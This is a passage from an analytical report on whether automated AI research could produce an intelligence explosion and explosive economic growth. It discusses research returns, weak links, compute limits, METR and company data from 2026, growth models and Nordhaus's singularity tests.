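By the same arithmetic, efficiency would become infinite in less than two more months, so the equation must stop being accurate soon after progress has sped up tenfold, if not before. The average value of a is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, when duplicated work should keep the gain to a factor of two at most. With the same r and an a of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years, so the choice of a matters less than the uncertainty about r.

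Existing estimates of r also measure how much compute a laboratory needs to train an AI system to a given standard. The number of AI researchers it can run depends instead on how much compute each one uses, and nobody knows whether research on reducing that has similar returns. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training, and including them would raise r.

### How strong the loop is now

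Better software makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more effort produces better software. This loop is incomplete because people still do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues test whether it is already strong enough for AI progress to accelerate by itself, which happens if each improvement in software leads to a larger one.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems. Past data suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set r at one because efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the leading laboratories' staff and computing power for experiments. With an r of one, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

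Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 put their own gain at about fourfold. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

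The 9% average is probably too high. People often overstate their own productivity, and engineers' labour is only one input to research. The survey also concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But the gain per point could have risen, which an average would not show. If the first eight points together raised productivity by 30% and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each recent point added about 15%.

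The threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of software progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If efficiency grew tenfold while research inputs tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, r is lower and the threshold is higher. They conclude that the loop is too weak now for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger, and they do not rule out such acceleration in the near future.

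### Tasks that still need people

In a 2025 paper, Benjamin Jones applied the idea of weak links to research. Cunningham and colleagues summarise him as arguing that extra AI labour becomes less and less valuable if people still have to do some of the tasks. A laboratory with millions of AI programmers but only twenty people who can choose promising experiments may spend most of its time waiting for those people to choose.

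Tadepalli calculates how much this limits progress. If AI labour is unlimited and people concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do, then

maximum research ÷ research by people alone = (1/(1 − automated share))^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The table shows the maximum when no task can replace another (σ = 0), at the elasticity Jones and Tonetti use for the economy (0.3) and at Tadepalli's main value (0.61).

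| Share of research tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 134,000 |

Weak links therefore allow a very large speed-up once AI does nearly all the tasks. But progress will keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over those that remain.

If a laboratory with fixed computing power gives AI more tasks, it has to spread the same AI workforce over all of them. To accelerate progress, it also needs each unit of computing power to do more work. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough, and very fast improvement in one cannot make up for slow improvement in the other.

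The test is whether r is above one when it is calculated from the efficiency of running AI systems instead of training them. Tadepalli estimates that, in logarithms, this efficiency grew by 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) and research staff by 0.86. That gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

For capability, the maximum in the table has to grow faster than research effort. Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli uses time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend that comes from more computing power, Tadepalli estimates that the maximum grows 3.45 times as fast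 as research effort.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges depend partly on judgment. The finding that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the limit is firmer, and it held in 80% of the draws.

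The capability estimate depends much less on weak links than on whether real research resembles METR's test tasks. Even with a σ of zero, the ratio would be about 1.35. But if the time horizon for real research grew less than 30% as fast as the measured one, the capability condition would not be met.

### Computing power, scale and time

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A million AI researchers with no more computing power than before might have many more ideas but be unable to test most of them.

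In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether research labour can make up for scarce computing power, using changes in the relative cost of the two. Their results depended on how large experiments need to be. Labour can replace computing power fairly well if experiments of a fixed size remain useful. But if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the two are strong complements, and better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion.

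More efficient software does not remove this limit. Suppose a laboratory can afford 100 experiments a year, each a hundredth the size of its largest training run. New software that halves the cost of computing makes each of these experiments half as expensive, but it also allows a training run twice as large. If experiments have to stay at a hundredth the size of the largest run, the laboratory can still afford only 100 a year. The best reply is that researchers can already predict the behaviour of large models from some very small ones, and automated researchers might find better ways to do so. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and call for more data from the companies.

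Growth in computing power may also have inflated the historical estimates of r. Suppose researchers and experimental computing grew equally fast and each contributed half of the progress. An estimate that counts only researchers might give an r of 1.4, but if computing power were fixed, the relevant figure would be 0.7 and progress would slow down. Nobody knows how much each contributed, because the companies do not publish how they divide their research spending.

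A related problem is that some algorithms pay off only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular inventions. They found that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brought large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in little runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an extreme case:

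capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. If AI software has worked like this, automated researchers could soon exhaust what a fixed stock of computers can do.

But laboratories may have found large-scale algorithms because they expected more computing power each year. An AI system told to make progress on fixed hardware would have reason to look for algorithms that suit that hardware, as university laboratories with few computers already do. This reply is plausible, but no leading laboratory has yet had to rely on such a search.

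Each round of improvement also takes time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and Ord shows that such delays limit how explosive the loop can be. Suppose every round doubles efficiency, the first takes a year, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into two years. But if every round must take at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and AI progress cannot become infinite by any finite date, however large each improvement is.

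This rules out an intelligence explosion only in the strict sense. If rounds in the example could shrink to three months but no further, efficiency would end up growing 16-fold a year instead of doubling, which is four years' progress at the original pace. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally slow as AI approaches some limit.

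Laboratories can shorten a round by improving an existing model after its main training or by making training more efficient. The fastest loops are probably also the most limited. Ord's example is an AI system that repeatedly rewrites the software through which it is used. Each rewrite could take seconds, but the gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself did not change.

### Linked loops in software and hardware

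Most of these obstacles are worse when computing power is fixed. AI could also improve chips and chip factories, which would give software researchers more computing power. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out when linked technologies accelerate together. For software and hardware, neither of which would accelerate alone, the condition is

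(1 − s) × (1 − h) < x × y

s is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in software raises the yearly amount of further software progress, and h is the same percentage for hardware. The cross-effects, x and y, are how much software and hardware each help progress in the other.

If s and h are both 0.8, each technology would slow down by itself. The left side is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If x and y are both 0.3, the right side is 0.09, and the two technologies accelerate together. If x and y are both 0.1, the right side is 0.01, and progress still slows down. An r below one for software therefore doesn't rule out acceleration.

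Chan and colleagues also report that if AI automates research in both fields fast enough, an intelligence explosion is possible in principle even though some tasks are hard to automate. This condition does not determine how long the explosion would take. Because new chips have to be manufactured, linked loops might accelerate over years, where software alone would need only months.

### Automated research in 2026

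AI systems now do a substantial part of the research on AI. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

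Current AI systems write code, run experiments and sometimes choose which experiment to run next, and they help build better AI systems. No earlier research tool did anything comparable. ENIAC, DNA sequencers and AlphaFold each automated a single step of research, and even chip-design software left engineers to decide what to build.

It is less clear how much coding agents speed up research. METR (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as much code as before, but that code output is hard to convert into research productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa argues in its *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Only 4 of 18 people surveyed at Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

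A direct comparison of costs was less favourable to AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while older models gained nothing. The agents found a few cheap improvements and then mostly stalled. This contest had already used up many easy ideas, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models. The result is therefore better evidence of diminishing returns than of what AI can do now.

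METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 3.6 months, compared with the 4.3 months in Tadepalli's calculation. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, if the answers are easy to check. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier. In OpenAI's own work, the length of task that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Such a gap between tests and real research could make Tadepalli's capability condition fail, although five months at one company is a short record.

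AI has also done research that few people could do. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

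OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that such results began to appear one after another once the company upgraded to a better model, and suggests that AI research could see a similar surge as soon as 2027. The proofs make it hard to argue that insight is a weak link in research because only people can supply it. But mathematicians can test an idea without a data centre, and a computer can check a finished proof. In AI research, the need to run experiments could still hold back a system with plenty of good ideas.

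If the loop is getting stronger, AI progress should be speeding up. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case the company's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, whereas standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown. Part of the contrast arises because the loss fell so slowly in the earlier period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the company made most of its progress in other stages of development. Ord also worries that OpenAI's method of measurement may explain the shape of the curve.

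OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. After studying Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR, by contrast with OpenAI, thinks AI's work on research probably caused most of this speedup, and it is confident that faster growth in training computing did not.

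AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around that time, laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

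METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Both companies also kept investing in computing power, so we can't tell from either record whether AI progress would accelerate without that investment.

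## From faster AI research to faster economic growth

Faster AI research would raise economic growth only if the resulting systems were useful well beyond AI research. The historical evidence is more informative about this step from research to growth than about the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because economists have long records of how new technology affects growth and almost no records of automated AI research.

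### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide the abilities of AI systems into narrow capabilities, which improve AI software, and broad capabilities, which produce economic output. The research loop needs only the narrow ones. If AI became superb at finding cheaper ways to train models but no better at running a hospital or a building site, progress in AI software could accelerate while the economy grew at the same rate as before.

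Faster software progress accelerates broad capabilities only if the benefit from each software gain doesn't shrink too quickly. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 15%, but cuts by 19% the amount that a further 1% gain in efficiency adds to broad capabilities. The growth rate of broad capabilities is then multiplied by 1.15 × 0.81, or about 0.93, at each doubling, so their growth slows even as software progress accelerates.

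Cunningham and colleagues find a narrow acceleration plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while data on other practical work may be scarce. It could still include much of mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check, and could eventually speed up other work.

Faster AI research would also be easier to sustain if it spilled over into the wider economy. AI companies buy computing power with revenue and investors' money, and both depend on AI being useful to customers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even without better software, but they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

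AI might also speed up growth by doing research in other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this would produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing hundreds of times faster. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort should grow far faster than it ever has.

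TFP growing at 1.2% a year rises about 3.3-fold in a century. If the returns to research, r, are one third, as one estimate suggests for the American economy, compressing that rise into a decade would take about 36 times as much research as everyone has done so far. AI systems might supply that much thinking, but experiments would have to keep up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts much less acceleration in particle physics and drug development than in mathematics or computer science. Institutions' fixed schedules can also cause delays. During the pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice.

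### A workforce that money can build

The case for explosive growth starts from the fact that a company with more money can buy more machines but cannot create more people. If AI systems and robots could replace human workers, investment could add workers as well as machines, which would restore the loop from output to people to ideas that Davidson describes.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

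Y = A K^β

where A is the level of technology and K is capital, which now includes AI workers and robots. If research effort grows in line with capital, A eventually rises in proportion to K^r, so output rises in proportion to K^(β+r). If people invest a fixed share of output, then, ignoring depreciation,

growth rate of K = investment share × Y/K = constant × K^(β+r−1)

Growth therefore rises with scale whenever β + r is above one. If twice as many factories, machines and workers produce twice as much, β is 1 and any r above zero is enough. Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of 0.32 for the American economy, and at that value a β of 0.7 would also be enough. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for AI software on fixed hardware, where r alone has to exceed one, because an economy can also grow by building more machines and AI workers.

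But an economy can meet the condition and still accelerate slowly. If β is 1 and r is 0.32, each doubling of capital raises the growth rate by at most 25%. Growth that started at 3% a year would take more than ninety years to reach 30%. A forecast of explosive growth within a few decades needs something else to raise growth quickly at the start.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the low cost of AI workers could speed up economic growth. The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or $424,000 of capital per worker. They estimate that enough computing hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software used that hardware as well as the brain uses its own, and each AI system did the work of an average American worker, an economy that invested 20% of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. This result requires no technological progress and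 holds even with delays of a few years in investment.

But the $15,000 covers only computing, and many jobs also involve physical work. If robots raised the average cost of a machine worker to $30,000, the economy would have to invest 32% of its output, by the same formula. At $75,000 it would have to invest 62%, far more than people normally save. The case for explosive growth therefore depends heavily on cheap robots as well as capable AI.

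Other growth models give similar results when machines can replace labour. *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within twenty years raises growth roughly tenfold, to 18% a year, while wages fall by about 85%. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* finds that even partial automation can have very large effects, because companies can add AI workers much faster than populations grow. These models agree partly because they share the assumption that investment can expand the supply of labour.

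Erdil and Besiroglu note that regulation and shortages of land or energy, among other things, could still slow growth. They report that Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI.

### Simulations based on past automation

Jones and Tonetti forecast much slower change, using a model they fit to American automation since 1950. In the model, new ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for research that produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel, and weak links, the tasks that hold back total output, slow it down.

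They simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would be with constant growth.

In the other future, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Charles Jones presented revised figures in May 2026. Growth in this case now starts at 4.7% and reaches 13% by 2040, while the historical case barely changed.

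The long-run outcome depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, growth explodes in both futures. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. They suggest that tasks such as running a kindergarten and helping someone with dementia through a confused night may need people for decades.

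For example, if machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and people kept the remaining 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. After that, it could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining work.

If AI follows the historical pattern, however, different assumptions about the last tasks produce indistinguishable growth paths for the next 75 years. The record of automation since 1950 therefore cannot show which assumption is right, because it fits a future in which growth eventually explodes about as well as one in which it fades.

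### What the measure of increasing returns means

Jones and Tonetti also consider an intermediate case, in which the part of the work left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Whether growth then explodes depends on a measure of increasing returns:

measure = r × (human gain + (capital share ÷ labour share) × machine gain)

The two gains are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. Jones and Tonetti use one third for r, 0.5 for the human gain, and a long-run capital share of about 36%. The machine gain is 4.13 in the historical case and 9.96 in the computer case, which gives

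historical pattern: 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95

computers: 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 9.96) = 2.06

A measure of 0.95 means that when the economy grows by 1%, the extra research and investment eventually raise output per person by 0.95%. Each round of growth produces a slightly smaller one, so the process doesn't explode. At 2.06, each round produces one about twice as large.

Even the historical case ends in very fast growth. With a measure below one, growth in income per person settles at

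measure × population growth ÷ (1 − measure)

or 19% a year if population grows by 1%. The economy takes so long to approach this rate that it makes little difference this century. The figure is also extremely sensitive, since a measure of 0.90 would give 9%.

Small changes can push the measure above one in the historical case. If r were 0.4, as some estimates for the American economy suggest, the measure would be 1.14. A long-run capital share of 38% would also be enough, and the actual share in 2023 was 42%. But crossing the threshold would not bring an explosion soon. By a rough formula in the draft, with a measure of 1.14 and initial growth of 2%, income would take more than 350 years to become infinite, ignoring population growth. For the computer case, the same formula gives about 23 years and the full simulation gives almost 40.

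The estimated pace of past automation matters more than the exact threshold. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation that shows this:

measure ≈ (0.5 + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and 3 is the economy's initial growth rate in percent. The table applies it to the automation rate that ChatGPT estimated for private business, 1.7% a year, and to half that rate.

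| Elasticity σ | Measure at an automation rate of 1.7% | Measure at 0.85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.73 |

If the measure were 0.57, long-run growth would be about 1.3% a year, lower than today. So the forecast that AI will slowly accelerate growth, even if it only continues past trends, depends on a language model's count of automated tasks.

### What the simulations leave out

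The simulations are a poor test of an intelligence explosion because Jones and Tonetti automate research and ordinary production together. Research in their model uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so the model cannot represent a future in which AI takes over AI research years before it can rewire a building.

Coey similarly objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so a better way to train AI counts the same as a better way to lay bricks. The model therefore has no separate feedback loop for AI. Its value of r is also an average for the whole economy. Estimates of r for AI research are several times as high, though they measure progress in software rather than in economic output.

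Modeling the AI loop separately would not necessarily make the simulated economy grow much faster. If people still did many essential tasks outside research, those tasks could soon limit the growth from much better AI. But better AI could also automate those tasks sooner, and we cannot tell from the simulations which effect would be larger.

Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that companies can accumulate through investment. This would bring the model closer to models of explosive growth and ease its main constraint, the slow growth of human labour. Coey also doubts that the process of discovery will keep working as it did before AI, since AI may help scientists find and combine earlier results. Coey does not estimate the effects of these changes, and admits that proposing such extensions is far easier than building them.

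The computer case has a different weakness, which is that it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual trend, because all machines begin improving at the computer industry's pace at once. The dates are therefore less useful than the intervals between them. If such a change began in 2030 and machines could eventually do every task, the March figures would imply growth of nearly 10% around 2050 and infinite income before 2070.

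Jones and Tonetti also keep the elasticity between tasks fixed, although it is probably higher over decades than over days. A low elasticity matters much less if machines can do all the lagging tasks. Other things, such as energy, would still limit growth, but human labour would not.

Past automation was gradual mostly because each machine did only a few tasks. A robot that could learn almost any job might take over many of the remaining tasks within a few years, which would break the pattern that the simulations extend. Someone who expects such robots by about 2030 could accept everything Jones and Tonetti say about weak links and still forecast growth of 30% by 2040. The historical data can neither refute nor support this forecast, because no earlier machine had that ability. Charles Jones's example of self-driving cars is less encouraging, because they have taken more than twenty years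 to develop since a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

### Much more code, a few more releases

Software development is one of the first industries in which AI agents do a large part of the work, so weak links should already be visible there. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

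Some tools completed code as developers typed, some agents worked alongside the developers, and others worked alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
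| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions of software) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by 30%. At each stage, people still had to check the work, combine it with other work or decide what to do next. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. If the two matter equally at the start, unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 26% without more human effort.

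This elasticity is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, and is some of the best direct evidence for weak links in work with AI. But the estimate covers only the first 30 weeks after adoption. Factory owners took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and software companies may also find better ways to use AI once they change how they review and release code. The effect on commits also grew when better models arrived.

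The figure for releases is less certain than the one for commits. Among the agents that worked alongside developers, Anthropic's Claude Code increased releases by 29%, while the other two had almost no measurable effect. Agents that worked alone could not publish releases, so the study attributes none of the increase to them. Counting releases also misses any increase in what each one contains. Counting lines of code can overstate output, because AI often writes more lines than a task needs.

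Consumers seem to have gained even less. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps became more common from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or people may have needed longer to find the good ones. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

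That omission matters for AI research because much of its code is for internal experiments. A laboratory can benefit from a faster training program without releasing it or finding customers. Some of the weak links that hold back the software industry would therefore do little to slow AI research, which could speed up well before the wider economy did.

### Forecasts for the next decade

Economists who forecast the next ten years usually treat AI as a tool for existing work. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published in 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated the gain with a version of Hulten's theorem, which for small changes gives

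TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average saving on those tasks

In an article for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would meaningfully affect about 4.6% of tasks in the American economy within a decade, with an average gain of about 14%. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives roughly 0.66% over ten years, or 0.06% a year. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu expected GDP to rise by more, 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

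In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence on tasks and savings. Jones and Tonetti report the result as 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure. The results differ so much because the formula multiplies two uncertain numbers. If AI affected 20% of tasks and saved 35% on each, the gain would be 7% over ten years.

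Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast directly from history, assuming AI would raise productivity growth about as much as past technological revolutions did. The table compares these forecasts with one from *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD study that also accounts for how quickly firms adopt AI.

| Forecast | Added productivity growth (points a year) | Total gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.06 | under 1% |
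| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25–0.6 | 2.5–6% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | 0.7 | 7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from history | 0.8–1.3 | 8–14% |

Even the highest of these forecasts implies an ordinary boost from a general-purpose technology, like those from electricity and computers. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) attribute the differences between such forecasts to the choice of models and assumptions.

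Acemoglu's inputs now look too low, at least for programming. The 14% figure came from studies of early AI tools, while Demirer and colleagues find that newer tools nearly triple the number of commits. The estimated gain also depends on how output is measured. Software is about 2% of the American economy. If the same effort produces 2.8 times as much software, the unit cost falls by 64% and the formula gives a TFP gain of about 1.3%. If it produces 1.3 times as much, the unit cost falls by 23% and the gain is about 0.5%.

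Neither calculation includes what better software might do for research, or what would happen if AI replaced workers altogether. The forecasts for the next decade are therefore weak evidence against explosive growth. They assume that AI will remain a tool for a limited set of tasks, while the argument for explosive growth concerns what happens if AI can do much more.

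## Measured signs of an acceleration

Official statistics should eventually show whether AI is affecting growth much as electricity did or starting explosive growth. If its effect is like electricity's, productivity growth will rise by about a percentage point for a decade or two. If machines replace most human labour, other measures should also change, such as capital's share of income and the kinds of capital that firms buy. Some of these might change before growth does.

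### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) identified signs that would indicate an approaching singularity. He defines a singularity as a rapid and continuing rise in economic growth, and dates it from the year when growth passes 20%.

In the model, an economy uses labour and information capital, such as computers and software. The capital gets better at a steady rate h, so

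growth of output = capital share × (h + growth of capital) + labour share × growth of labour

The outcome again depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If it is below one, capital's share of income shrinks towards zero and better computers eventually make little difference. If it is above one, capital's share approaches 100%, and each unit of capital produces more every year without needing more workers. Because people invest a fixed share of output, capital also grows faster every year, and growth has no upper limit.

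The tests follow from this second case, in which productivity growth rises because the fastest-improving inputs make up a growing share of the total. Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital, so the average price of capital goods falls ever faster relative to wages. Nordhaus also expects quality-adjusted capital to grow faster than output. The results below are for the United States and come from Nordhaus's 2017 draft, except for the prices, which come from the 2015 draft.

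| Measure | Prediction | Result | When growth would pass 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | Keeps rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | No date |
| Capital share of income | Approaches 100% | Rose by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls ever faster | Fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then by 0.5% | No date |
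| Capital-output ratio | Rises ever faster | Fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | No date |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Approaches 100% | Rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | More than a century away |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He also estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and got 1.08 or 0.66 depending on whether he let technology favour one of them over time. Only the higher value allows a singularity.

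Statisticians might also have missed rapid improvements in information technology. If so, industries that bought the technology should have shown unexplained productivity gains, and few did. That check does not cover the technology that consumers buy directly, which is about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus calculated that understating productivity growth in those products by 10 points a year would hide only 0.025 points of total growth. This looks like a slip, since 2.5% of 10 points is 0.25 points, but even the larger figure is too small to conceal explosive growth.

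The dates in the table come from extending past trends until capital's share reaches 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% in Nordhaus's simulation. In his model,

capital share ÷ labour share = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((σ−1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity and effective capital is capital adjusted for quality. When the capital share rises from 40% to 80%, the ratio on the left rises sixfold. With the σ of 1.25 that Nordhaus uses in the simulation, this takes almost 7,800 times as much effective capital per worker. With a σ of 2, it takes only 36 times as much. AI that could do whole jobs would probably raise σ, and the capital share could then rise much faster than past trends suggest.

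### The tests in 2026

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson's group, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, now updates the tests every month. In July 2026, its *Tracking the economic singularity* found "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. Six of its twelve indicators were neutral, including the growth of output, labour productivity and TFP. Four gave mild evidence: real interest rates, electricity generation, the share of computing equipment in business equipment, and the share of software in the combined stock of software and research. Two gave strong evidence: the capital share, and the share of software and research in business capital.

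The lab's "strong" rating is weaker evidence than it sounds. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, holds that trend flat at its 2010 level, and simulates how far the series might drift by chance. A result above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong. A series that had been rising for decades can therefore score highly just by continuing to rise, and the lab describes both of its strong indicators as doing this. If nothing had changed, two or three of the twelve indicators would still have passed the 80% mark by chance. Six passed it, but several of those measure closely related things.

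The lab dropped the capital-output ratio because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. In Nordhaus's own model, once capital does nearly everything, output per machine rises every year, so the number of machines relative to output falls. When adjusted for quality, the ratio rises at first and then levels off.

The capital share has kept rising at about the pace Nordhaus found. The labour share is 53.0%, which leaves 47% for everything else. At 0.47 points a year, that remainder would take another 70 years to reach 80%, so his date of 2100 has hardly changed.

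Wages are a less useful test. In Nordhaus's simulation, output grows so quickly that wages rise ever faster, even as labour's share of income shrinks. In other models of full automation, wages collapse. The slow growth in real hourly pay, only 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, is therefore not clear evidence against a transformation.

### The recent rise in productivity

Output per hour in American nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the whole year it grew by 2.1%, close to the average of 2.2% since late 2019 and above the 1.5% of the previous cycle. The 3.6% is a preliminary figure from early November. The Commerce Department has since raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter by 0.9 points, so the productivity figure will probably rise too.

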